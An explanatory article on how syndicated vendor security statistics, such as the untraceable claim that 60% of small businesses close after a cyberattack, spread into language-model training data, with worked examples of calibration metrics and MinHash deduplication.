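# Syndicated security marketing in training data and the calibration of AI security advice

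## What are syndicated security marketing and calibrated advice?

Syndicated security marketing is writing about computer security that a vendor (a company selling security products or services) produces or pays for and that many websites republish, whole or lightly edited. It includes press releases, survey reports, sponsored articles and resellers' blog posts based on them. Some of it is useful because vendors see attacks that few other people see, but it also exists to sell things. The part republished most widely is usually a statistic.

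Advice is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an adviser attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims and about eighty are true, the adviser is well calibrated at that level. An adviser who sounds expert is still overconfident if only fifty are true.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connect the two subjects. They learn largely from web text, including vendor statistics, and people ask them which security threats to worry about and what to buy. If many sites repeat a figure, a model may present it as better established than it is. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but no known study has traced a figure all the way from the web through training to a model's answers.

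### One figure's journey

Larkfield, an invented vendor, sells email filters. It pays a polling firm to ask 400 IT managers twenty questions, including whether a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving something away) led to "a security incident of any kind" at their organisation in the past year. 248 of them (62%) tick yes.

At this point the figure has full provenance, meaning that anyone can find out who measured it, how, when and on whom. It is already somewhat unreliable, because the managers decided for themselves what counted as an incident and nobody checked. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, found a more serious problem in surveys of money lost to cybercrime, which also rely on unverified answers. In most of them, a handful of responses, sometimes only one or two, supplied the majority of the estimate. A yes-or-no question avoids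 this problem, so no single manager can move Larkfield's 62% by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

Larkfield's press release has the headline "62% of companies hit by phishing", which presents the managers' answers as a fact about companies. A real survey was reported in a similar way in 2026. Munshaw's *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026*, a post for the security vendor Sophos, describes a poll that Sophos commissioned from the research firm Vanson Bourne. Of the 5,000 IT and security decision-makers polled in 17 countries, only 5% said they fully trusted their security vendors. The accompanying press release, Sophos' *Only 5% of organizations have full trust in their cybersecurity vendors* (2026), reports this figure as a share of organizations instead of people.

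The next step is a newswire, which distributes press releases for a fee. PR Newswire (2025) says its online syndication network includes more than 9,000 digital outlets. Many sites post the releases as received. In October 2025, for example, PR Newswire (2025) announced in a release that its archive was open to AI systems. A month later, the website of the Australian news agency AAP carried nearly the same text under a new dateline (PR Newswire, 2025), with a note that AAP had no part in creating it. A crawler that collected both pages would have two documents from the same source.

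A trade journalist now rewrites Larkfield's release as "Six in ten firms breached by phishing", which turns an incident of any kind into a breach. The rewriting was milder in the Sophos case. ITPro's *95% of organizations don’t fully trust their cybersecurity vendors* inverted the figure, which is arithmetically correct but more alarming, while CIO Africa's *Only 5% Of Organizations Fully Trust Their Cybersecurity Vendors* stayed close to the release. Both named Sophos, so a reader could still trace the claim.

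The last person to repeat the claim is a reseller of Larkfield's filter, who writes on its blog, "Studies show that 62% of small businesses suffer a phishing breach every year." The reseller leaves out Larkfield's name, the date and the sample, and applies the figure to small businesses, which the survey was never about. The claim is now an unsourced figure, a statistic that circulates although no study behind it can be found. Such a figure may be false or merely unsupported. Real resellers also repeat unsourced figures. According to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die*, some still advertise that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack, although the organisation usually credited with that claim has disowned it.

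### From the web into the model

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly copies billions of public web pages into an open archive. Larkfield's 62% figure might appear there dozens of times in various wordings. Developers clean the archive's text before using it. They filter out pages they judge poor and deduplicate the rest, which means removing copies and near-copies of documents. FineWeb is one corpus produced this way. Deduplication should remove many reprints of the press release, but the reseller's sentence may well survive because it isn't a copy.

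The remaining text is combined with code, books and other text to form the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists Common Crawl among the sources and puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, alongside pages from the company's own crawler. European law requires these summaries, but they give little detail. The Dublin research lab AIAL had found 39 by August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes most providers for naming Common Crawl without the version, and all of them for not listing the specific websites they crawled. An outsider therefore cannot look up whether Larkfield's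 release went into either model.

Newswires want such text in training data. PR Newswire deliberately leaves its site open to AI crawlers, for training as well as search, and Business Wire advertises "direct access to all press releases" for language models. TMX Newsfile, another newswire, reports that the crawler for ByteDance's Doubao model has been among the most active on its network. These claims are pitches to paying customers. They are good evidence that AI crawlers can reach the text, but they reveal little about how much of it a model keeps.

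During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real token more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model picks up grammar, facts and stock phrases. After training on enough pages like the reseller's, it predicts "breach" as a likely continuation of "62% of small businesses suffer a phishing". Nothing in the procedure checks whether the sentence is true or labels it as an advertisement. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, states the general rule that patterns over-represented in the training data become over-represented in the output.

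After pretraining, a model can only continue text. Post-training makes it an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes how pretraining, in its case on a web-heavy mix, gives the model most of its knowledge, and post-training sharpens it on selected domains. So if the model knows Larkfield's number at all, it probably learned it in pretraining, while post-training did much to shape how it presents the number.

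The number can also reach a chatbot's answer through web search. A chatbot with search fetches pages when the user asks a question and uses them to write its answer, so a blog post from last week can affect the answer without any training. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that eight such tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested them. Chatbots seem to cite press releases themselves only rarely. In BuzzStream's *50 AI Statistics Digital PR and SEO Should Know (2026)*, syndicated releases make up 0.04% of the citations tracked in ChatGPT and Google's AI products, compared with 53% for blogs and similar content. BuzzStream sells software to publicists, and its count covers all topics, but it suggests that the number is more likely to reach a chatbot through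 the reseller's blog than through the newswire.

Eventually, the owner of a dental practice asks a chatbot whether she needs an email filter. The chatbot says yes, because 62% of small businesses suffer a phishing breach every year. She may well need the filter, but she cannot tell how far to trust the number.

### Measuring confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns confidence *p*, the share that are correct equals *p*. This is a property of many answers taken together, so no single answer can be calibrated.

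A model's confidence can appear as the probability it assigns to its own tokens, as a number it states ("I am 80% sure"), or as behaviour such as hedging and declining to answer. These signals can conflict, and the dentist sees only the text. Post-training can make calibration worse while improving accuracy. Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and found none.

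Overconfidence and underconfidence in a model can both harm defenders. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) describes an automated system that keeps a model's high-confidence findings and discards the rest. If the model is overconfident, the system may blame an attack on the wrong group. If it is underconfident, the system may discard a correct warning about a software flaw, leaving the flaw unfixed.

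Two measures are in common use, and zero is the best value of both. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *B*ₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each answer:

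$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model gives ten security figures, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten fall in one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The sum is 3.30, so the Brier score is 3.30 / 10 = 0.33.

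Now let the model say 60% every time. Confidence equals accuracy and the ECE falls to zero. The Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The model is calibrated on these ten figures, and it is no help at all to someone who wants to know which six to use. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, warn of exactly this case, in which right and wrong answers get identical scores. A third model, which says 90% for the six right figures and 10% for the four wrong ones, would be far more useful:

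| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six right, 10% for the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 |

ECE alone ranks the model that sorts the figures perfectly below the one that assigns 60% confidence to every figure. The Brier score correctly ranks the first model higher, because it also penalises a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of inflated confidence in language models, reports both measures for that reason.

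### Confident of what?

"I am 90% sure of that figure" can mean that the figure is widely quoted, that a named study reported it, or that it is true. In security, some of these are often true when others are not. Mahdy, a security practitioner writing for the professional body ISC2, discusses the claim that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. The figure is widely quoted, and IBM and the Ponemon Institute did report it, but Mahdy objects that the average mixes hard costs with speculative ones, such as lost customers, and that medians, when published, are usually far lower. A careful adviser could be nearly certain that the study reported the figure and that many people quote it, and still doubt that a typical firm would lose that much.

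The gap is wider for Larkfield's figure. It would be true to say that "62% of small businesses suffer a phishing breach every year" is widely quoted, but false to say that a study reported it, since the survey measured something else. Nobody knows whether the figure is true. Forty web pages carrying the number are strong evidence that people quote it, but they add almost no evidence that it is right, because they all go back to one questionnaire. A model that learned from all forty could soundly estimate how popular the figure is, but present the result as an estimate of how likely it is to be true.

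This also makes unsourced figures hard to score, because both formulas require knowing whether each answer was right, and for these figures no one can say. Suppose the four "wrong" figures from the model that states 90% for all ten are really unsourced. A tester who counts them as wrong gets an ECE of 0.30, and the model looks badly overconfident. A tester who leaves them out gets six right answers out of six and an ECE of 0.10, and the model looks slightly underconfident. Testers can avoid this problem by asking something checkable, such as whether a named study reported the figure, but the result then measures knowledge of sources. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a related distinction between when to believe an output, which calibration addresses, and what evidence supports it.

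The dentist's answer depends on several questions. Where do security figures without a source come from, and how much of the security text in training data is marketing or repetition? Does repetition make a model treat a claim as true? How accurate and how confident are models on security questions, and when does a wrong figure lead to bad advice? Possible remedies include filtering or deduplicating the training data and teaching models which sources are reliable. One way to teach this is metadata conditioning, which puts information such as the web address in front of each training document. Another remedy is source discernment during web search, meaning that a model changes its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

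## Where do security figures without a source come from?

The best-known unsourced figure in security is that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. Journalists and researchers have traced it back about fifteen years without finding anyone who measured it.

### The 60% claim

The figure can be traced back only to a 2012 infographic on the website of the National Cyber Security Alliance, a US nonprofit that promotes online safety. *How A Fake Cybersecurity Statistic Raced Through Washington* (Sjouwerman, 2017) quotes the news site Nextgov's finding that the infographic credited the figure to the antivirus firm Symantec but linked to no study.

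In April 2015 Jane LeClair, of a cybersecurity institute at Excelsior College, repeated the claim in testimony to the Small Business Committee of the US House of Representatives. That autumn Aguilar (2015), a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, wrote in *The Need for Greater Focus on the Cybersecurity Challenges* that by one estimate half of small businesses that suffer a cyberattack are gone within six months. In a footnote he cites LeClair, concedes that she gave no citation, and suggests that the number came from a 2012 "study" by the Alliance, by which he meant the infographic. Aguilar was more candid than most people who used the figure, but a reader who checked his footnote would still have believed that a study existed. He also wrote "half" and "cyberattack" in the text but "60 percent" and "data breach" in the footnote.

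Marks (2017), in *How A Fake Cyber Statistic Raced Through Washington*, reported for Nextgov that the claim appeared in a House bill with unanimous support from the Science Committee and in a companion Senate bill. Both bills would have had NIST, the government's standards agency, spend more of its resources on guidance for small businesses. A federal trade commissioner and the head of NIST's information technology laboratory had cited the figure in testimony, and a senator had used it in a letter to Amazon. Marks searched for a study behind the figure and found none. He also found no public study of how many small businesses close after an attack.

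A former congressional staffer told Marks that Congress has fewer experts to consult than it used to, so staff rely more on what other people tell them. The blogger Durusau, quoting the article, called the result "fact laundering". Someone gives a number to a member of Congress, the member repeats it without saying where it came from, and people can then cite Congress as the source.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance disowned the figure in its *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic*. The statement describes the figure as a third-party statistic from 2011 that did not come from the Alliance's own research and whose original source the Alliance cannot verify. The Alliance had removed the infographic and asked people to stop using the number, but this had little effect. Nextgov's *A Fake Cyber Stat Lives On in Congress* (2017) reports that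 the chairman of the House Small Business Committee cited the figure at a hearing on cyber insurance two months after Marks's article. The same committee had heard it from LeClair two years earlier.

In 2019 the chief operating officer of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an organisation that specialises in data breaches, posted the "half" version on LinkedIn. He had read it in a senator's news release, which he took to be a safe source. A former colleague asked him to prove it, and he couldn't (Identity Theft Resource Center, *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, 2021).

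The most persistent critic of the claim is the security researcher Adrian Sanabria. In *Myths and Lies in InfoSec*, Sanabria (2023) said that it "has no basis in reality". In an August 2026 talk, he reported that in nearly a decade of searching he had found 35 businesses worldwide that a breach had destroyed since 2001. Rankiteo's *Knights of Old*, an account of the talk, quotes him as saying of whoever started the claim, "They made it up." He may be right, but there is much stronger evidence that the claim is false than that somebody invented it. Nobody has found its origin, so the number could also be a garbled version of something real.

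### Testing it by arithmetic

A reader in 2012 could have tested the claim that 60% of small businesses close after an attack, even without finding its source. Multiplying 60% by the share of small businesses that suffer an attack gives the share of all small businesses that would close because of one if the claim were true.

NCSC's *More than half of New Zealand businesses experiencing cyber threats* (2025) gives a recent figure for the first number. In this survey for New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, 53% of small and medium-sized businesses said they had experienced a cyber threat in the past six months. Sixty percent of 53% is 32%, so if the claim were true, roughly a third of the country's smaller firms would close because of half a year's attacks. A second half-year at the same rate would bring the total to more than half. Official business statistics in rich countries usually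 show about one firm in ten closing each year for any reason.

British figures fail the same test. PYMNTS's *Analysts Challenge US House Data On SME Cybersecurity* (2017) questioned the 60% claim but repeated, without comment, a British analysis in which 80% of small and medium-sized firms hit by cyberattacks do not survive two years. It also cited a survey in which 71% of smaller firms had been the target of some kind of security breach. Together, the two figures imply that 57% of Britain's smaller firms would close.

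This test is weak because it depends on what counts as an "attack". A "cyber threat" in the New Zealand survey may be as minor as a scam email that nobody opened. If every such email counts, nearly every business is under attack all the time, and there would be no businesses left, as CTOvision remarked after the technology company Cisco repeated the 60% claim. A defender of the claim could reply that it covers only serious attacks. If 1% of firms a year suffered an attack bad enough to stop work, and 60% of those closed, that would be 0.6% of all firms, too few to notice among the 10% that close anyway. Closure rates therefore can't refute this narrower claim, though they can refute the broad one.

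Sanabria's numbers are strong evidence against the narrow version of the claim. The telecoms company Verizon, which also sells security services, counted 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized businesses in the year to October 2025. If 60% of those breaches had led to closure, 4,291 businesses would have closed in a single year, but Sanabria has documented only 35 closures in twenty-five years. His list is certainly incomplete, because a five-person firm can close without anyone writing about it. But even if he missed 99 closures for every one he found, the true number would average 140 a year, about a thirtieth of 4,291.

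Some firms do close because of a breach. Most of the 35 had fewer than ten employees and closed within two weeks of the breach. The largest exceptions include Knights of Old, a British haulage company with 750 employees that shut down in 2023 after a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. It was already in financial trouble, and its insurance paid out eight months too late. Small business owners have reason to worry about an attack, but 60% is not a usable estimate of the risk.

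### How real surveys go wrong

After its embarrassment on LinkedIn, the Identity Theft Resource Center ran its own survey. Hundreds of small business owners and leaders answered, and 58% reported a data or security breach. Three quarters of those had had more than one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most firms don't survive their first.

But the new figures have problems too. In the survey, 65% of the small businesses put their losses above $250,000. The Center also quotes research in which only 27% of small businesses with employees expected their 2020 revenue to exceed $200,000. Typical respondents therefore reported losing more than a typical small business takes in. Either they ran unusually large firms or many of them overestimated their losses. The dates are also odd. Nearly 80% of the breached companies placed a breach in the previous two years, yet 28% said that getting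 back to normal had taken three to five years. Repeat victims may explain part of the overlap. The Center published enough for readers to find these problems, whereas the 60% claim comes with nothing to check.

One common fault in such surveys is self-selection. People who have suffered a crime may be keener to answer questions about it than people who have not. Florêncio and Herley show how much this matters when victims are rare:

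$$\text{estimated rate} \approx \text{true rate} \times \frac{V_r}{N_r}$$

Here *V*ᵣ is the share of victims who respond and *N*ᵣ is the share of non-victims who do. Take 10,000 firms, of which 200 (2%) had a breach. If half of the victims and a tenth of the others reply, the survey gets answers from 100 victims and 980 non-victims, which gives a breach rate of 9.3%. A larger sample doesn't help, because victims are still more likely to reply. Florêncio and Herley suspect this bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which found ten times as many victims as estimates made without surveys.

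The bias is smaller when victims are common, but it is still there. If managers who had suffered a phishing incident were twice as likely to answer Larkfield's questionnaire, a true rate of 45% would produce its 62%.

Vague questions cause a different error, because respondents answer about whatever bothers them. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, one person reported a loss of $999,999 from "theft of intellectual property". Summaries of the answers can also be vague. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026) reports that over half of small businesses "can't confirm a clean security record", which could include both firms that had an incident and firms that don't know whether they did. Mahdy similarly criticises the popular claim that human error causes 95% of breaches, which he traced to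 survey answers about the "primary cause" of a breach. In those answers, "human error" could mean anything from a mistyped command to an ignored alert.

The largest errors come from questions about money. Suppose a country has a million small businesses and a survey reaches 1,000 of them. Of these, 980 lost nothing to cybercrime and 19 lost $2,000 each. The national estimate then depends on the one firm that remains:

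| Loss reported by the last firm | Average over all 1,000 firms | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $40 | $40 million |
| $50,000 | $88 | $88 million |
| $500,000 | $538 | $538 million |

Suppose each firm in a survey represents 1,000 firms nationwide. If one firm lost $50,000 and its owner types an extra zero, the estimate of national losses rises by $450 million. Underreporting by the same firm could lower the estimate by at most $50 million, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Mistakes and exaggerations therefore tend to raise the average.

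The same thing happens in real surveys. In that same identity theft survey, the researchers discarded the answers of two of the nearly 5,000 respondents. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of national losses, more than tripling it. The Commission's published estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, and Florêncio and Herley doubt that identity theft really collapsed and recovered in that time.

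They recommend ignoring any survey that conceals its method and any loss estimate given without a median (the middle value) or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. In the last row of the table, the median loss among the 20 victims is $2,000 and the average is $26,900. A gap that wide is a sign that very few answers determine the average.

They concluded that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the cybercrime surveys then available. That is fair for national totals of losses but too sweeping for surveys in general. Shostack (2011), in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, argued for a small exception, even though a book he co-wrote had called security surveys too flawed to serve as evidence. Herley later helped run a survey with a far larger sample than most vendors' polls have. Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*,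 asked a nationally representative sample of 11,953 Americans about their experience of cybercrime, arguing that carefully designed surveys are needed because victims often don't report crimes to the government.

### IBM's breach costs

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report avoids some of these problems. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, confidentially surveys organisations that have recently had a breach. The edition that the blogger ryarmst examined in *IBM Uses Bad Science While Pushing “AI”* covered 553 of them. Since every participant is a victim, the rarity of victims does not shrink the sample, and IBM's headline figure is a cost per breach, so nobody has to extrapolate it to a whole country. But a survey of victims alone can't show how likely a breach is, and Mahdy's objection about averages implies that IBM's figure is a poor guide to what a typical victim pays.

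The report is weakest in explaining why some breaches cost less. IBM claimed that extensive use of security AI and automation "delivered cost savings of nearly USD 1.8 million" per breach. As ryarmst points out, organisations in the survey had only classified their own use of these tools as none, limited or extensive, and IBM then compared the groups' average costs. It did not clearly define "AI/automation" or examine what the tools had done during any breach. Organisations with more money and better security teams probably buy more of these tools, and they would probably handle a breach better even without them.

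For example, suppose ten well-run firms lose $3 million each in a breach, ten badly run firms lose $5 million each, and AI tools make no difference to either group's losses. If eight of the well-run firms and two of the badly run ones use the tools, users lose an average of $3.4 million and non-users $4.6 million. A report could attribute the $1.2 million difference to the tools, even though it comes entirely from how well the firms are run.

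Security AI and automation tools may well help, and IBM's comparison is consistent with that, but it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of being a well-run organisation. IBM's report nevertheless recommended the tools, with links to two IBM products.

Other vendors now repeat the claim. Astra's *55 Small Business Cyber Attack Statistics 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security testing, cites IBM's 2025 data to say that companies using AI and automation extensively "saved an average of $1.9 million". The causal claim came from IBM, which had been writing about savings for years. Someone who traced the number would find a real report that makes the same mistake, so having a source does not by itself make a figure trustworthy.

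### The MIT Sloan paper

Academic authorship doesn't guarantee that a figure has a source either. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the vendor Safe Security published a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025). They collected 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

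The paper's table shows how it reached that number. The table lists eight groups with their attacks, from LockBit with 815 down to Funksec with 74, and the eight totals add up to 2,272. The paper labelled each group as AI-enabled or not, then counted every attack by the groups labelled AI-enabled. It did not establish that AI played a part in any particular attack. A group that had once used a chatbot to polish an email would have had all its attacks counted.

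The 81% figure therefore depends on eight labels. Without LockBit's label, the share falls to 52%. The evidence for some of the labels is weak. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose headline warned that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a date after the period the count covers. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

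The claim is also stronger in the paper's executive summary than in its analysis. The analysis attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the executive summary reads "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks." The trade press repeated the stronger version. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic was based on "comprehensive, real-world data". Rosenquist (2025) repeated the finding in a blog post that the Security Bloggers Network then syndicated to another site.

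Security researchers objected that autumn. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it described, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont monitors many of those groups and said the description was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he had laughed at the title and laughed harder at the method. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and posted a note that it was being updated. According to Techzine, it also gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title. Techzine adds that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board.

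Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI is growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. Those points are reasonable, and THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) supports the first, reporting research in which AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. But it is odd to call for a way to measure criminals' use of AI in a paper that already gave a figure for it to two decimal places.

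In October 2026, CBS News reported a very similar figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). This figure may be more accurate than the earlier one, because attackers have had two more years to adopt much better AI. But "linked to" is as vague as "AI-enabled", and the headline doesn't make clear whether AI ran the attacks or drafted the ransom notes.

### The case for vendors' data

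People who ignored everything security vendors publish would have very little information left. Victims call security companies after a break-in, and these companies can watch attacks arrive on their customers' machines, which governments and universities mostly cannot do. Experts told Nextgov in 2017 that there was little public research on the subject and that most data came from private companies.

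Even Sanabria relies on incident reports from vendors, including Verizon's. His 2026 slides for the Defenders Initiative, his research project, recommend them as sources of evidence, along with government investigations and cyber insurers' reports on the failures that led to claims. He also used Verizon's count of breaches to dispute the 60% claim.

Insurers' reports are a fairly new resource. In 2010 an executive at the insurer Chubb told a conference that her industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data" on cyber incidents. Insurers now have claims to learn from and a financial reason to measure losses correctly, since they lose customers if they overestimate the risk and lose money on claims if they underestimate it.

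Incident records have a large advantage over opinion polls because an investigator has looked at what happened. For example, Verizon (2026) reports that 48% of the breaches in its latest annual study involved a third party such as a supplier. Few managers could have estimated that share from memory. The figure gives a small business a reason to ask how its suppliers protect their data.

Incident data can still mislead. Mahdy notes that claims such as "ransomware increased 500%" often come from vendors that count detections on individual machines, so a single campaign that reaches thousands of computers looks like thousands of attacks. A security company's customers may also differ from everyone else, in which case its data would not represent the wider population.

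Publishing the method helps with all of this. Readers could use simple arithmetic to see what was wrong with the MIT Sloan figure because it was published with the count for each group, and ryarmst could criticise IBM's savings claim because the report described how Ponemon had sorted the organisations. But a published method doesn't supply missing data. About a third of the breaches that Verizon confirmed were at small and medium-sized businesses, but to work out the dentist's chance of a breach from that, we would also need to know how many such businesses there were and how many breaches Verizon never heard about.

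## How much of the security text in training data is marketing or repetition?

Most of the security text in FineWeb, a corpus cleaned from Common Crawl, is repetition. When one research team removed near-copies from the security text it found there, only a sixth remained. The marketing share is less certain because nobody seems to have measured it for security text. In German web text on all subjects, marketing makes up a little over a third.

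### Finding the security text

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built an AI security assistant. They searched for training text in about 24.5 billion FineWeb documents from 2013 to 2024, using a classifier, a small model that sorts documents into categories. They had trained the classifier on forum posts and papers already categorized as security or something else. It flagged about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or roughly 67 billion words.

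The paper's table gives this text's share of FineWeb as 0.51% of documents and 0.52% of tokens, but the body of the paper gives it as 0.77% of the corpus. About half a percent is the safer figure because the table's shares match its counts (125 million is 0.51% of 24.5 billion).

Even that figure depends on the classifier's accuracy. On a test set of web articles, 94% of the texts it flagged were about security. It may do worse on the open web, where security texts are so rare that even a low error rate could account for a large share of what it flags. If it wrongly flagged one in 500 of the documents that aren't about security, about 49 million of the 125 million would be false positives.

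In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) extracted far less security text from FineWeb. Their classifier scored each document from 0 to 1, and they kept those above 0.003, which totalled 15.3 billion tokens. They chose that cut-off because GPT-4o judged fewer than half of the sampled documents below it to be about security. Documents scoring above 0.9 totalled only 1.21 billion tokens. Estimates of the security text in FineWeb therefore range from about 1 billion to 90 billion tokens, depending on the classifier and the cut-off.

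Yu and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Trend Micro, picked a seed set of text by hand. They took 90.5 million tokens from websites and official data releases, including news, books, Wikipedia and the attack catalogues of the nonprofit MITRE. Security companies' sites supplied 65.8 million of those tokens, or 73%. Trend Micro's threat experts added another 100 million tokens, nearly all of them in short descriptions of software vulnerabilities, which lowered the company sites' share of the whole set to 34%.

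Not all of this company text is marketing. It can include FAQs and instructions for programmers as well as product descriptions, and a page on configuring a firewall is useful whoever wrote it. The company pages may also have influenced the rest of the corpus, because Yu and colleagues trained their classifier to look for text resembling the seed set. It may therefore have favoured pages that read like a vendor's website. Suryanto and colleagues later put the seed set into a collection they describe as coming from "trusted cybersecurity sources", so the same company pages also went into RedSage's training data.

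### Three kinds of repetition

Yu and colleagues found many duplicates in their 15.3 billion tokens. Removing them left 2.57 billion, 83% fewer, and they kept the smaller set because a model trained on deduplicated text had performed better. The number of documents fell from 20.3 million to 3.4 million, so deduplication removed an average of about five near-copies for each document it kept.

Larkfield's 62% figure could be repeated in three ways. A crawler may collect the same page from the newswire's site again and again over the years. Forty news sites may post the press release as received. Or forty people may put the claim into their own words, as the trade journalist and the reseller did. What survives depends on how developers deduplicate. FineWeb's developers treat each crawl separately, because in their tests this gave better results than deduplicating the whole corpus at once. Roughly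 speaking, the two methods leave the following:

| Repetition | Documents left after deduplicating each crawl separately | Documents left after deduplicating all crawls together |
|---|---|---|
| One page, collected in 30 crawls | 30 | 1 |
| One text on 40 sites, all in one crawl | 1 | 1 |
| One claim, reworded on 40 sites | 40 | 40 |

How often FineWeb repeats a text depends largely on how long the text stays online and how often the crawler revisits it. A product page that a vendor leaves up for ten years may appear more often than a press release that forty sites posted and soon deleted.

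This also makes the 83% cut poor evidence of syndication. FineWeb's developers had already removed most near-copies within each crawl, so those Yu and colleagues found came mainly from different crawls, and many were probably the same page collected again.

German academic websites contain very little marketing, but crawling them repeatedly still produces a lot of duplicate text. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) extracted text from 786 million pages captured in 26 crawls of these sites between 2012 and 2025. Removing exact copies left 111 million texts, a cut of 86%. Trend Micro's security text contains about as much repetition.

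Suryanto and colleagues also deduplicated across crawls, which reduced 125 million documents to 52 million. But they had already mixed in general educational text, so the reduction doesn't show the duplicate rate for security text alone.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

Comparing every pair among 125 million documents would take nearly 8 quadrillion comparisons. Both security teams avoided this with MinHash, a method that reduces each document to a short list of numbers and looks for matching lists. It works as follows:

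1. Split each document into overlapping runs of five words. Larkfield's headline, "62% of companies hit by phishing", gives two runs: "62% of companies hit by" and "of companies hit by phishing".
2. Define the similarity *s* of two documents as the number of different runs they share, divided by the number of different runs found in either.
3. Put every run through a hash function, a formula that turns text into a random-looking number, and keep only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their runs. The two documents therefore have the same smallest number with probability *s*.
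4. Do this with 112 different hash functions, and divide the resulting 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8.
5. Treat two documents as near-copies if all eight numbers match in at least one band.

The eight numbers in a band all match with probability *s*⁸. A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − *s*⁸, and all 14 bands fail with probability (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. The chance of catching a pair is what remains:

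$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The chance of detecting a pair is 0.9996 at a similarity of 0.9, 0.77 at 0.75, and 0.05 at 0.5.

A few edits can lower the similarity substantially. Suppose Larkfield's release has 404 words, which make 400 different five-word runs. Changing a word alters all five runs that contain it. If an editor changes 20 words spread through the text, 100 runs change. The two versions then share 300 runs, and each has 100 that the other lacks, so the similarity is 300 / 500 = 0.6.

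| Words changed out of 404 | Runs shared | Similarity | Chance of catching the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 375 | 0.88 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 350 | 0.78 | 87% |
| 20 | 300 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 40 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

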